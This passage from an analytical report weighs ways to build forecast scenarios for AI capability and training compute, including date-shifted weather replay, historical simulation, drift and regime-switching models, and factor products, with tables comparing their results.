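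Dependence between nearby quarters is almost impossible to check. Resampling the later quarters singly or in two-quarter blocks gives nearly the same spread, which is consistent with independence. But a cycle of a year or more, such as one caused by chip generations or large training runs, could easily go unnoticed in nine values.

The most important premise is that future changes will resemble past ones, and it has already failed once. At the end of March 2024, the pool contained quarterly gains of 0, 0, 0 and 1.1 points. The largest annual gain it could produce was 4.4 points, but the frontier gained 18.0 over the next four quarters. Forecasts made in a steady period look much better. In mid-2025, the five quarterly gains since the break implied an average annual gain of 16.9 points, with a standard deviation of 3.6, and the frontier gained 14.5 over the next four quarters.

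The post-break range of 10.7 to 21.0 points therefore holds only if the pace since April 2024 continues. Resampling from this pool can't produce a quarterly gain larger than 6.6 points, which is one reason the bootstrap fails for extremes, and none of the resampled years gains less than 8 points. A forecaster who thinks progress could stall, or jump as it did in 2024, has to add that possibility from outside the pool.

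## Moving past history to a new starting point

Resampling cuts the past into quarters or short blocks and joins them in a new order. A shifted history avoids the joins by keeping a whole stretch, such as one year, and moving it to the start of the forecast. Electricity forecasters developed this method for temperatures, which return to about the same level every summer, so they only have to move the dates. Forecasters of AI also have to move the level, because the frontier won't return to where it was in 2023.

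### Replaying past weather

Electricity demand depends heavily on temperature, and nobody can predict the temperature at noon on a particular day next August. Utilities therefore estimate what demand would be if the weather of some past year came again. The fixed-date method does this for every year on record:

1. Take the hourly temperatures of one past year and assign them, date by date, to the year of the forecast.
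2. Put them into a model that converts temperature, and usually the hour and the day of the week, into electricity demand. This gives one demand path for the year.
3. Repeat with each of the k past years to get k equally likely paths.
4. For each hour, read the 1st to 99th percentiles from the k values.

The demand model accounts for growth separately. The simplest one that Xie tested is

demand = β₀ + β₁ × GSP + β₂T + β₃T² + β₄T³

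where GSP is the economic output of North Carolina and T is the temperature. The powers of T allow demand to rise in both hot and cold weather. The past year supplies only T, so a scenario with the weather of 1985 still has the economy of the forecast year.

The grid operator PJM uses a version of this method called weather rotation. Under its manual effective 30 June (PJM, 2026), forecasters run the demand model with the actual weather of many past years and find the highest demand in each season under each year's weather. The median of these peaks is the main forecast, and the 10th and 90th percentiles represent mild and extreme weather.

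### Shifting the dates

With the fixed-date method, a utility with five years of temperatures gets five scenarios, which is few for estimating 99 percentiles. The shifted-date method adds scenarios by also moving each year's temperatures up to n days earlier or later. With n = 1, the weather of 10 July 2003 falls on 9, 10 or 11 July, depending on the scenario. Each year gives 2n + 1 scenarios, so k years give (2n + 1)k. Five years and shifts of up to six days give 65 scenarios.

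Xie gives two reasons why the extra scenarios are realistic. Seasons can come a few weeks early or late, so one year's August weather may resemble another year's July. Demand also depends on the day of the week, so a heatwave that peaked on a Sunday would have caused a different load on a Wednesday. Shifting keeps the hours in order, which preserves runs of hot days.

In its load forecast report, PJM (2014) used the weather of 1974 to 2012 to generate 507 scenarios. That is 13 for each of the 39 years, the number that shifting each year's weather by zero to six days in either direction would produce.

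### Which method forecast demand best

Utilities had used these methods for years without a formal comparison, according to the forecasting researcher Hong. *Temperature Scenario Generation for Probabilistic Load Forecasting* (Xie and Hong, 2018) compares the fixed-date method, the shifted-date method and a block bootstrap. The bootstrap divides the year into nine-day blocks and fills each one with temperatures from the same dates in a randomly chosen past year, which keeps the blocks in season. Xie generated 100 artificial years this way and added them to the real ones. Using 500 or 1,000 made almost no difference.

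The main test used data from an electricity cooperative in North Carolina, with temperatures from 1976 to 2005. For each year from 2006 to 2011, Xie fitted the demand models to the previous three years and forecast demand for every hour of that year. The second model added the month, weekday and hour to the simplest one, and the third also included holidays and the temperatures of preceding hours. Neural networks with similar inputs led to the same conclusions.

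A second test used public data from GEFCom2014, a forecasting competition, with temperatures from 2001 to 2010 and a single test year, 2011. The table gives quantile scores, for which lower is better.

| Demand model | Years of history | Fixed dates | Shifts of up to 6 days | Block bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplest | 1 | 18.02 | 12.09 | |
| Simplest | 10 | 10.71 | 10.14 | 10.79 |
| With calendar | 1 | 15.35 | 10.11 | |
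| With calendar | 10 | 8.42 | 7.85 | 8.51 |
| Fullest | 1 | 15.49 | 10.02 | |
| Fullest | 2 | 11.32 | 8.59 | 13.20 |
| Fullest | 10 | 8.29 | 7.70 | 10.19 |

Shifting improves the fullest model's score by 35% with one year of history and by 7% with ten. Part of the 35% gain comes from having any spread, because a single unshifted year gives the same value for all 99 percentiles. In the North Carolina data, adding unshifted years beyond about 15 brought no noticeable improvement, and shifting by more than four days added little with more than five years of history.

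For the two simpler models, the bootstrap nearly tied with the fixed-date method because of how the test was designed. These models use only the current temperature, and for any given hour the bootstrap draws from the same k temperatures as the fixed-date method. The quantile score treats each hour separately, so it can't measure any benefit from the new sequences that the bootstrap creates. Those sequences matter for totals and peaks over a longer period, and earlier researchers had used this bootstrap to forecast peak demand.

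For the fullest model, which does use earlier temperatures, the bootstrap is clearly worse. Xie suggests this is probably because temperature jumps unrealistically where two blocks from different years meet. In one simulated week of August 2006, the first four days came from 1998 and the rest from 1994. With two years of history, half of the joins should link blocks from the same year and avoid these jumps, compared with only a tenth with ten years. But the bootstrap's disadvantage is about 1.9 points in both cases, so the jumps may not be the whole explanation.

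A year's ECI gain is a total over four quarters, so the order and grouping of fast quarters affect it. The load forecasts are therefore weak evidence against using a block bootstrap for AI. They are better evidence that a short record of a repeating series can yield more scenarios if forecasters shift its dates slightly.

Other ways of generating temperature scenarios may work even better. *Short-term scenario-based probabilistic load forecasting* (Khoshrou and Pauwels, 2019) arranges hourly data as a matrix and generates temperature scenarios using singular value decomposition, which breaks a matrix into a few basic patterns. On the GEFCom2014 data, they report better forecasts than the two best scenario-based models with a similar set-up. They also changed the demand model, so the improvement doesn't come from the scenarios alone.

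### How far to shift

For the North Carolina data, the score was 168.91 with one unshifted year and 91.21 with the best combination of years and shifts. Xie counted any combination that achieved at least 95% of this improvement, a score of 95.09 or lower, as good enough. A simple rule summarises how much shifting that takes:

k(n + 1) > 30

The next table compares the rule with the measured results.

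| Years of history, k | Smallest shift that is good enough | Best shift | Largest shift that is good enough | Smallest shift under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 days | 26 days | 32 days | 30 days |
| 2 | 9 | 19 | 39 | 15 |
| 4 | 5 | 19 | over 40 | 7 |
| 5 | 3 | 16 | 39 | 6 |
| 10 | 2 | 17 | 38 | 3 |
| 20 | 1 | 16 | 39 | 1 |

The smallest adequate shifts give values of k(n + 1) between 20 and 40, so 30 is a rounded middle value with no theoretical basis. Since k years produce k originals and 2nk shifted copies, the rule effectively counts each copy as half a scenario. With 30 years of history, Xie found no need to shift. By that standard, PJM didn't need to shift its 39 years of history either, but PJM was forecasting seasonal peaks, which depend on which weekday the hottest weather falls on.

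On the competition data, the rule leads to a good enough score for seven of the ten record lengths. It fails for one, two and six years of history, though the six-year score of 8.02 only narrowly misses the threshold of 8.00. Even where the rule fails, it improves the score a lot. One year of temperatures with shifts of up to 30 days scored 8.50, about the same as eight unshifted years. All these scores come from 2011 alone, so they also depend on how typical that year was.

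Large shifts make forecasts worse because they put weather in the wrong season. If the average temperature follows a smooth yearly wave from 10 degrees below its mean to 10 above, a six-day shift would change the expected temperature by at most 1 degree. A 30-day shift would change it by up to 5 degrees in spring and autumn, making the range of scenarios too wide, and lower it by 1.3 degrees at midsummer, making the hottest weeks too mild. In the competition data with ten years of history, the score falls from 8.29 without shifts to 7.61 with shifts of 13 to 19 days, then rises to 7.91 at 37 days.

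### Moving the level

Banks use a different method, historical simulation, which applies the percentage changes in prices on past days to today's portfolio. If a share index stands at 1,000 today and fell 2% on some day in 2015, one scenario for tomorrow is 980. The level of the index in 2015 doesn't matter, and neither does the date, because the method gives every past day equal weight.

Wang (2021), in *Discriminating modelling approaches for Point in Time Economic Scenario Generation*, explains that the method assumes independent changes from one unchanging distribution, which market data often contradict. Calm and turbulent periods alternate, so a change from a calm month understates the risk in a turbulent one. Filtered historical simulation corrects for this by rescaling each past change:

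new change = past change × (current volatility / volatility at the time)

Volatility here is the typical size of a daily change. If volatility was 1% when the index fell 2% and is 3% today, the scenario becomes a 6% fall, to 940. Forecasters often estimate volatility with a GARCH model, in which each day's variance depends on the variances and squared surprises of previous days. Wang instead tested a version that takes volatility from the VIX, a measure of how much investors expect US share prices to move.

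In Wang's tests on the S&P 500, two neural networks performed better than both filtered historical simulation and a GARCH model. But such networks usually need a lot of data, and thirteen quarterly ECI gains provide far less than daily share prices do.

Long-range weather scenarios also have to shift the level of past records, because the climate is warming. A tutorial from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI, 2024) adjusts the hourly weather of 1980 to the climate that a global climate model projects for 2050. The order of hot and cold days comes from the 1980 record, and the level comes from the climate model. A forecaster could adjust AI history the same way, but would need a trusted projection of the new level, which is usually what the forecast is meant to provide.

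### Ten past years of the ECI

For the ECI, the forecaster takes four consecutive quarterly gains and adds them in order to the July 2026 level of 162.5. Percentage gains, which banks use, would make no sense here because the scale's zero is arbitrary. The year from April 2024 added 18.0 points to a level of 126.9, a gain of 14%. Applying 14% to the July 2026 level would add 23 points, but a different choice of zero would give a different result.

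The data set contains ten one-year stretches if they start a quarter apart:

| Start of the stretch | Gain in first six months | Gain in last six months | Gain in the year | ECI in July 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 0 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 163.6 |
| July 2023 | 0 | 4.2 | 4.2 | 166.7 |
| October 2023 | 1.1 | 9.7 | 10.8 | 173.3 |
| January 2024 | 4.2 | 12.7 | 16.9 | 179.4 |
| April 2024 | 9.7 | 8.3 | 18.0 | 180.5 |
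| July 2024 | 12.7 | 5.3 | 18.0 | 180.5 |
| October 2024 | 8.3 | 5.1 | 13.4 | 175.9 |
| January 2025 | 5.3 | 6.7 | 12.0 | 174.5 |
| April 2025 | 5.1 | 7.9 | 13.0 | 175.5 |
| July 2025 | 6.7 | 7.8 | 14.5 | 177.0 |

The average gain is 12.2 points, with a standard deviation of 5.3. Mixing two editions of Epoch AI's table makes little difference. In the September edition alone, the ten gains range from 0.3 to 18.1 points, and each is within 1 point of the corresponding value above.

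Every path in the table is a sequence of quarters that really happened. Other series can be taken from the same dates, which preserves any delay of two or three quarters between them. However, a one-year stretch also preserves coincidences. The first two scenarios combine the record's fastest growth in chip capacity with its slowest growth in capability, and anyone planning for these scenarios would have to decide whether that combination could happen again.

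### How many independent years there are

The ten scenarios overlap, so they provide less evidence than ten independent ones would. Neighbouring stretches share three of their four quarters, and at most three of the ten can be fully separate. Separate years starting in April have gains of 1.1, 18.0 and 13.0 points, and those starting in July have gains of 4.2, 18.0 and 14.5.

The overlap can also be expressed as an effective number of independent years. If the quarterly gains are independent and equally variable, two yearly totals that start j quarters apart have a correlation of (4 − j)/4. For m stretches, the average is then as precise as the average of

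m² / [ m + 2 × Σ (m − j)(4 − j)/4 ], with j running from 1 to 3,

separate years. With m = 10 this is 100/35, or 2.9. If the forecaster uses only the six stretches after the 2024 break, it is 1.9.

Overlap also gives some quarters more weight than others. The first and last quarters of the record each appear in one stretch, while the middle seven each appear in four. Half of the stretches contain at least one of the two exceptional quarters of late 2024, when the first reasoning models came out.

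This problem becomes severe for two-year scenarios. The record has six stretches of eight quarters, with gains from 19.1 to 32.5 points, and all contain both exceptional quarters. Scenarios built from these stretches imply that something like the arrival of reasoning models is certain by mid-2028. Their final levels would look reassuringly narrow, ranging from 181.6 to 195.0, because all six scenarios repeat the same event.

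Starting a stretch on every possible day wouldn't help much. There are 823 possible starting days from 1 April 2023 to 1 July 2025, but the resulting scenarios would all be built from the same 17 record-setting releases after GPT-4. Moving the starting day slightly can also change a scenario considerably. In the September edition, the frontier stood at 130.0 on 11 September 2024 and at 136.6 a day later, after OpenAI released o1-mini. The gain over the following year is 20.0 points from the first date and 13.4 from the second. A one-day shift in weather data moves a heatwave by a day, but in a frontier series it can remove the largest advance on record from the scenario.

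### Adjusting slow years to the current pace

A forecaster also has to decide whether to rescale the stretches that start in 2023 to the faster pace since April 2024. Filtered historical simulation, which rescales past changes by volatility, suggests a way to do this. The ECI has only one gain per quarter, too few to estimate volatility at each date, but a forecaster can use the average pace instead and multiply old gains by the ratio of the new pace to the old.

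The answer depends heavily on the estimate of the old pace. The ratio is about 1.9 in Epoch AI's longer history and 14 in the thirteen-quarter data set, which starts just after GPT-4. An alternative adjustment adds the difference between the two averages, 3.7 points, to each old quarter. The next table applies each adjustment to the four quarters before April 2024 and leaves the later gains unchanged.

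| Treatment of the four early quarters | Lowest year | Average year | Highest year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 1.1 | 12.2 | 18.0 |
| Multiply by 1.9 (Epoch AI's longer history) | 2.1 | 12.6 | 18.0 |
| Multiply by 14 (the data set's own averages) | 12.0 | 18.1 | 31.6 |
| Add 3.7 points to each quarter | 12.0 | 15.9 | 20.6 |
| Leave them out | 12.0 | 14.8 | 18.0 |

Multiplying by 1.9 hardly changes the slow years, since a quarter with no gain stays at zero. Multiplying by 14 turns the small gain of early 2024 into 15.8 points in one quarter, more than twice the largest gain recorded. Adding a constant is the most sensible of the three adjustments, and it resembles how utilities take the weather from the past and the growth from a demand model. But it turns three quarters without progress into ordinary ones, so the scenario set no longer includes a pause.

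If the forecaster thinks another model could lead without rivals, as GPT-4 did, the unchanged stretches are worth keeping at a lower weight than the others. If not, leaving them out is simpler than rescaling them and gives a similar average. The forecaster can't settle this choice from the data, which contain only one such lead.

### Whether the weather methods carry over

Date-shifting works for temperatures because of several facts about weather that have nothing to do with the arithmetic:

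1. The pattern repeats every year.
2. The timing within the year varies by days or weeks, so a small shift gives another plausible year.
3. Decades of records exist, with many separate years to draw on.
4. Temperature is an input to the forecast, and a separate model handles growth in demand.

AI progress has no known yearly cycle. In the nine quarters of ECI data since the break, gains averaged 5.4 points in the last quarter of the year and 2.7 in the first. Each average comes from only two values, and the largest difference among four groups this small would often be that big by chance, so the gap is weak evidence of a rush of releases before the holidays. Longer cycles are possible, for example if capability follows new generations of chips, but three years of data would contain at most two of them.

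Without a cycle, a stretch of history has no correct position and no natural limit on how far it can be moved. The year that began in July 2024 can be moved to start in July 2026, but the calendar gives no reason to prefer it to the year that began in April 2024. The starting date of the historical year only determines which past events the scenario includes.

Xie's rule of thumb doesn't suit the ECI either. It came from hourly electricity demand, and the number 30 reflects how quickly temperatures change with the season. With three years of history, the rule requires shifts of at least ten days. A ten-day shift would leave most yearly ECI gains unchanged and alter a few by several points, depending on whether a release date fell inside the shift. If the forecaster counted in quarters, the rule would require shifts of ten quarters in a record of thirteen.

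The fourth condition suggests a more promising use. A forecaster could shift the history of something that drives AI progress, such as chip deliveries, and use a model to estimate the resulting capability. But the joint record of deliveries and capability is still too short to build a reliable model of the link between them. Deliveries have also had a structural break of their own, so their history is less suitable for replay than that of temperatures.

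No published forecast of AI compute or capability appears to use date-shifting, so there is no direct evidence of how well it works for these forecasts. Adding past ECI gains to the current level is easy, but the ten resulting scenarios don't support reliable percentiles, and none can include a yearly gain larger than the largest in the record.

The stretches are more useful as individual test cases. A developer whose safety tests take six months could check its plans against the second half of 2024, when the frontier rose 12.7 points. The same rise from July 2026 would bring the ECI to 175.2 by the end of the year. The developer can check whether its tests would finish in time without knowing how probable that path is.

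## Scenarios in which the trend changes again

Scenario sets built from the nine quarters since April 2024 assume that the average pace of those quarters will continue. To allow for another change in trend, a forecaster needs a probability of a change in any given quarter and a distribution for the growth rate that would follow. The ECI record contains very little information about either, so the forecaster has to estimate both mostly from other evidence.

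### The random walk with drift

The usual starting point is a model without any future breaks. In a random walk with drift, each change is a fixed average, called the drift, plus random noise:

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

Here y is the logarithm of a technology's performance or cost, μ is the drift and n is the noise. For the ECI, y can be the score itself, because the scale is already roughly logarithmic. An unusually large gain in one quarter raises every later level, as also happens when a forecaster adds up resampled gains.

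Nobody knows the true drift, so the forecaster estimates it from the average of the last m changes. As in the earlier ECI forecasts, the error then comes partly from future noise and partly from the estimated pace. The two are independent, so their variances add:

error variance = s² × (t + t²/m)

Here s² is the variance of the noise in one step, t is the number of steps ahead, and the t²/m term comes from estimating the drift. For a two-year ECI forecast from the quarters since the break, s² is 2.7, m is 9 and t is 8. The expected gain is again 31.6 points. Its standard deviation is 6.4 points, but would be 4.6 if the drift were known exactly.

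The noise variance is also an estimate, so the forecaster should use a Student-t distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom instead of a normal distribution. This widens the 90% range for the two-year gain from 21.2–42.1 points to 19.8–43.5, which puts the ECI between 182 and 206 in mid-2028.

### How the formula did on 53 technologies

*How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) tests this model on many technologies. From yearly cost records for 66 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, beer and polystyrene, it keeps the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. For each technology and each possible starting year, it estimates the drift from only the five most recent changes and forecasts the cost in every later year on record, up to 20 years ahead. This gives 6,391 hindcasts. To pool the errors, it divides each one by the technology's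 estimated noise.

The errors grew with the length of the forecast roughly as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large. Farmer and Lafond attribute the difference to dependence between years, since an unusually good year tended to precede another one. They let part of each surprise carry over into the next year:

yₜ − yₜ₋₁ = μ + vₜ + θvₜ₋₁

The v terms are independent noise, and θ sets how much carries over. In the error formula, the following expression then replaces t + t²/m:

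[ −2θ + (1 + 2(m − 1)θ/m + θ²) × (t + t²/m) ] / (1 + θ²)

When θ = 0, this is the original formula. A value of 0.63 matched the forecast errors well at almost all horizons from one to 20 years. Using that value would raise the standard deviation of the two-year ECI forecast from 6.4 to 8.4 points.

The ECI may not need the full correction. Many of the cost figures are yearly averages, and averaging makes neighbouring changes correlated even if the underlying cost follows a pure random walk. The ECI data are quarter-end values, so they don't have this problem. A θ of 0.63 also implies a correlation of 0.45 between neighbouring changes, but successive ECI gains since the break are almost uncorrelated.

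When Farmer and Lafond estimated θ from the individual series, the weighted average was only 0.25, too low to explain the forecast errors. Short series give poor estimates of θ, but structural breaks may also be part of the reason. A change in drift makes forecasts worse, and a model with constant drift can reproduce those errors only with a higher θ. Farmer and Lafond did not model breaks, but their hindcasts include the breaks that occurred. The standard deviation of 8.4 points can therefore be used as a rough allowance for breaks, if AI has them about as often as these technologies did.

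For most of these technologies, breaks in the trend can't have been very disruptive. Forecast errors fell steadily as the estimation window grew from 4 to 16 changes, as they should if the drift is constant. There was also little sign of more extreme errors than a Student-t distribution would produce. But in forecasts more than 11 years ahead, costs tended to fall somewhat more slowly than predicted.

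### Switching between a slow and a fast regime

The simplest way to include future breaks is to assume that the series switches between two regimes, each with its own average growth rate and level of noise. Hamilton (2005), in *Regime-Switching Models*, explains that a model of the whole record has to include the probability of a change, because nobody could have predicted the past change with certainty. A forecaster who gives only the averages before and after the change, and treats its date as fixed, leaves out that probability.

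In Hamilton's basic model, that probability depends only on the current regime. One parameter gives the chance of staying in the slow regime for another quarter, and another gives the chance of staying in the fast one. The analyst observes the gains but not the regimes, and uses Bayes' rule to infer which regime is more likely:

P(slow | gain) = w × f_slow(gain) / [ w × f_slow(gain) + (1 − w) × f_fast(gain) ]

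Here w is the probability of the slow regime before seeing the gain, and each f is the likelihood of that gain in one regime.

Suppose a forecaster is sure that the ECI is now in the fast regime, which averages 4.0 points a quarter. Each quarter, the fast regime has a 5% chance of switching to the slow one, which averages 0.3 points, and the slow regime has a 75% chance of continuing. If the next gain is only 1 point, the probability of the slow regime rises from 5% to 28%. After a second gain of 1 point, it is 71%. Because the probability rises gradually, the forecaster doesn't have to decide whether each disappointing quarter is a break in the trend.

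The 5% is hard to choose because, as Hamilton notes, many series have too few transitions to estimate such probabilities accurately. The ECI has stayed in the fast regime in all eight quarters when it could have left, so the best-fitting chance of leaving is zero, which would rule out a return to slow growth. But a chance as high as 31% a quarter would still produce eight stays in a row 5% of the time. At that rate, the ECI would have a 95% chance of leaving the fast regime within two years.

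A two-regime model also can't produce a new growth rate. In its forecasts, the ECI could return to its 2023 pace but could never speed up to 8 points a quarter, because no past regime was that fast.

### Drawing a growth rate that has not occurred before

*Forecasting Time Series Subject to Multiple Structural Breaks* (Pesaran, Pettenuzzo and Timmermann, 2004) removes that restriction. It treats the growth rates of past regimes as draws from a common distribution, estimates that distribution, and draws the growth rates of future regimes from it. Hamilton's model is the special case in which the distribution contains only a few fixed values.

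For the ECI, a simulation based on their method would work like this:

1. Draw the number of past breaks, giving more probability to numbers that explain the record better.
2. Draw the current average gain and noise level from the values that fit the latest regime.
3. Draw the probability of staying in this regime for another quarter.
4. For each future quarter, use that probability to draw whether a break occurs.
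5. After a break, draw a new average gain and noise level from the common distribution, and a new probability of staying.
6. Draw each quarter's gain from the regime then in force and add it to the level. For a frontier series, count a negative gain as zero.
7. Repeat the steps several thousand times to make the scenario set.

Step 3 starts from a Beta distribution, a distribution for probabilities with two parameters, a and b. After n observations in the current regime, Pesaran and colleagues update it to Beta(a + n, b + 1). *The Contribution of Structural Break Models to Forecasting Macroeconomic Series* (Bauwens, Koop and colleagues, 2011) sets a and b to 1 in its tests, which makes every probability from 0 to 1 equally likely at the start. This implies an average 50% chance of a break every quarter before any data come in. With nine ECI quarters since the last break, the updated distribution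 gives a 68% chance of another within two years. Adding 1 to b counts the current regime as if it had already ended, and leaving b unchanged lowers the chance to 44%.

Step 5 is even less certain for the ECI, because the forecaster has to estimate the common distribution from only two past regimes. These averaged 0.3 and 4.0 points a quarter, which gives a mean of 2.1 and a standard deviation of 2.6. If growth rates are normally distributed, a 95% confidence interval for that standard deviation runs from 1.2 to 83 points a quarter. The two averages also depend on how the forecaster measures the regimes. Epoch AI's rates of 6 points a year for non-reasoning models and 14 for reasoning models are equivalent to 1.5 and 3.5 a quarter, with a standard deviation of 1.4.

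A Bayesian analysis can exclude absurd values with a prior, but the result then depends mostly on that prior. Bauwens and colleagues warn that a vague prior for a new regime can produce extreme forecasts. They also test Koop and Potter's way of linking regimes, which centres the new growth rate on the latest one instead of on the average of all past regimes. With that method, the ECI's expected pace after a break would be 4.0 points a quarter instead of 2.1.

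There is some evidence that modelling future breaks improves forecasts. Pesaran and colleagues forecast US Treasury bill rates more accurately with their method than with methods that ignored breaks, especially over long horizons. But that was a single series. Bauwens and colleagues compared several break models with simpler ones on 39 quarterly and 21 monthly US economic series:

| Series and forecast | Break model best on point forecasts | Simpler model best on the whole distribution |
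|---|---|---|
| Quarterly, 1 quarter ahead | 85% of series | about 80% |
| Quarterly, 4 quarters ahead | 77% | about 80% |
| Monthly, 1 month ahead | 67% | 95% |
| Monthly, 12 months ahead | 67% | 100% |

The simpler models that did well on the whole distribution were mostly autoregressions fitted to a recent window. The average differences between the two groups were not statistically significant on either measure, but the pattern is still a concern for anyone building a scenario set, which needs a good spread as well as a good central forecast. Bauwens and colleagues think at least part of the contrast comes from the width of the forecast distributions. Their longest forecasts are for one year, so the results are weaker evidence about two-year forecasts, where a break has more time to affect the outcome.

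### One break in 3.25 years

If breaks arrive at random at a constant rate, the best single estimate of that rate, based on one break in 3.25 years of ECI data, is 0.31 breaks a year. The chance of at least one more within two years is then 1 − e^(−2 × 0.31), or 46%.

But many other rates are compatible with one observed break. At 0.008 breaks a year, the chance of seeing one or more in 3.25 years is 2.5%, and at 1.7 breaks a year, the chance of seeing one or none is also 2.5%. These two rates are the ends of a 95% confidence interval, and across that interval the chance of another break within two years ranges from about 2% to 97%.

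A slightly longer record narrows the range only a little. Epoch AI's extended history covers about four and a half years to mid-2026, and counting one break in it gives a range from 1% to 92%. Even ten breaks in 32.5 years, which is the same rate as in the shorter record with ten times the data, would leave a range from 26% to 68%.

The next table shows how much the choice affects the two-year ECI gain. The calculation allows at most one new break, which can come at the start of any quarter. In one version, the new pace is equally likely to be either of the past two, 0.3 or 4.0 points a quarter. In the other, the pace is equally likely to halve or double. The noise stays the same, and for simplicity individual gains can be negative. Each cell gives the mean gain, with the standard deviation in brackets.

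| Chance of a break within two years | New pace from past regimes | Pace halves or doubles |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 31.6 (6.4) | 31.6 (6.4) |
| 10% | 30.8 (7.5) | 32.1 (8.0) |
| 50% | 27.1 (10.6) | 34.1 (13.1) |
| 90% | 21.9 (12.9) | 36.9 (18.4) |

Break probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90% are all within the 95% range. Whether allowing for breaks raises or lowers the average forecast depends on the assumption about the new pace, and the ECI record is too short to test that assumption. The 8.4-point standard deviation from Farmer and Lafond's correction is close to the values for a break probability of 10%, so the evidence from their technologies favours the upper rows.

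### Where the missing information could come from

One convenient way to state a prior for the break rate is as imaginary data, such as two breaks in 20 years (formally, a gamma distribution). The forecaster adds the real record of one break in 3.25 years. If the combined data have k breaks in T years, the chance of at least one break in the next two years is

1 − ( T / (T + 2) )ᵏ

| Prior | Imaginary data | Chance of a break within two years |
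|---|---|---|
| Based on US economic series | 2 breaks in 53 years | 10% |
| Expert who expects a break every ten years | 2 breaks in 20 years | 22% |
| Almost no prior information | half a break in 0 years | 51% |
| Expert who expects a break every year | 2 breaks in 2 years | 62% |

The first row uses a round figure based on the 39 quarterly series, none of which had more than three breaks between 1959 and 2011. But the count depends on the data's frequency. Ten of the 21 monthly series had four or more breaks under at least one of the models, and three series had breaks in monthly data but none in quarterly data. A borrowed break rate therefore depends on what was counted as a break.

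Forecasters can avoid having to count trend breaks by using the errors of trend forecasts for other technologies. Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts measure these errors, whatever caused them. But those technologies may have little in common with AI. Farmer and Lafond classify 39 of the 53 as chemicals, and all the series measure the cost of a product, not the score of the best model on a changing set of tests. They also call it "a bold assumption" that all technologies follow the same kind of random process.

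Farmer and Lafond defend their approach by pointing to its results. Transistor costs fell by about 39% a year and milk costs by 2%, yet after rescaling, the forecast errors fitted one distribution. The errors also grew in much the same way when they removed half of the technologies at random. This second check provides little evidence about AI, because a random half of the collection is still mostly chemicals.

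The ratio of noise to drift doesn't depend on the units, so it allows a more direct comparison between the ECI and other technologies. For yearly changes, this ratio is about 0.5 for transistors, 0.8 for computer memory and 1.0 for DNA sequencing, three of the fastest-improving technologies in the collection. For the ECI it is 0.4 over the full thirteen quarters, somewhat like transistors, but only 0.2 since the break. Progress since the break looks unusually steady, but nine quarters may have been too few to include a disruption. This is a reason to prefer the wider borrowed errors to the narrow ones from the post-break data alone.

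Even the forecast errors borrowed from other technologies may understate the chance of a stall. Farmer and Lafond chose the 53 technologies using their full histories, and left out 13 others that showed no significant improvement, including nuclear power, whose costs rose. A forecaster partway through a technology's history can't know which group it will end up in.

Experts can consider events that have no precedent in the data, such as a planned change in training methods or a coming shortage of electricity. Their judgement is harder to check, because they rarely make enough comparable forecasts to reveal a consistent error. Farmer and Lafond report that forecasts of US nuclear costs were too low by roughly a factor of three for several decades. They list shared information, herding and vested interests among the sources of bias, and recommend using expert forecasts alongside statistical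 ones. For the ECI, it would help to ask experts separately for the chance of a break within two years and for the pace after it, since many combinations of the two could produce the same two-year forecast.

A forecaster who trusts none of these sources can use a fixed grid of cases without probabilities. The cells below give the ECI gain from July 2026 to June 2028 if the pace stays at 4.0 points a quarter until the break. With no break, the gain is 31.6.

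| Start of the new pace | Progress stops | Pace halves | Pace doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | 7.9 | 19.8 | 55.4 |
| July 2027 | 15.8 | 23.7 | 47.5 |
| January 2028 | 23.7 | 27.7 | 39.6 |

A grid shows which uncertainties affect a decision. For example, a safety team that could cope with a gain of 40 points by mid-2028 would be in trouble only if the pace doubled before about the start of 2028. That team could concentrate on estimating the chance of an early acceleration, without having to agree on how likely breaks are in general. A grid gives no percentiles, though, so someone who needs a 95th percentile still needs a scenario set.

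## Scenarios built from causes and limits

Past ECI gains are a poor guide to how an electricity shortage, or AI systems that greatly speed up AI research, would affect future gains, because neither has clearly affected the record yet. To account for these, a forecaster can model the causes of growth. Forecasters usually split a series into factors, give each factor a range, draw a value from each range and multiply the values. Training compute suits this method because it is a physical quantity with a simple formula.

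### Training compute as a product

For a single training run,

training compute = number of chips × operations per second per chip × utilisation × run length in seconds

Utilisation is the share of a chip's theoretical speed that a developer achieves in practice. Suppose a developer runs 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 100 days. Each chip can perform 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, and at 40% utilisation the run uses 3.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a little less than the estimate for GPT-4.5. Each H100 cost roughly $24,000 to $48,000, including servers and networking, so the cluster would cost $2.4 billion to $4.8 billion.

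Forecasters often start from spending instead. The number of chips equals spending divided by the price per chip, so spending times performance per dollar can replace the first two factors. Multiplying growth in spending by growth in the number of chips would count much of the same growth twice. Adding run length can cause a similar mistake, because the cost of a run already reflects its length. Run length should be a separate factor only if spending means the purchase price of the cluster. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a training run grows 3.5 times a year and chip performance per dollar grows 1.49 times a year. Multiplying the two gives growth of 5.2 times a year, close to the measured growth in training compute of 5 times a year.

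The next table uses the purchase price to forecast growth over two years. The middle value for cluster cost continues the trend of tripling each year, and the range around it is an assumption. The range for performance per dollar comes from an Epoch AI estimate that it grows 1.25 to 1.47 times a year. For run length, the low value assumes no growth, the high value assumes continued growth of 1.4 times a year, and the middle value falls between them.

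| Growth over two years | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest cluster | 4.5 | 9 | 18 |
| Performance per dollar | 1.56 | 1.84 | 2.16 |
| Run length | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.96 |
| Training compute | 7.0 | 23 | 76 |

The high value for cluster cost is four times the low one, but the high value for the product, 76, is about 11 times its low value, 7. Whether these are reasonable limits depends on how the factors are related. If the three factors are independent and each has a 5% chance of falling below its low value, all three will do so in only one of every 8,000 scenarios on average.

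On a logarithmic scale the product becomes a sum, so its variance is

var(ln C) = Σ var(ln Fᵢ) + 2 × Σ cov(ln Fᵢ, ln Fⱼ)

where C is training compute, the F terms are the factors and the second sum covers each pair once. Treating factors as independent sets the second sum to zero. If the ranges above are 90% ranges and the logarithms follow normal distributions, the results are:

| Relation between the factors | 5th percentile | 95th percentile |
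|---|---|---|
| Independent | 10 | 51 |
| All rise and fall together | 7 | 76 |
| Cost and run length move in opposite directions | 16 | 34 |

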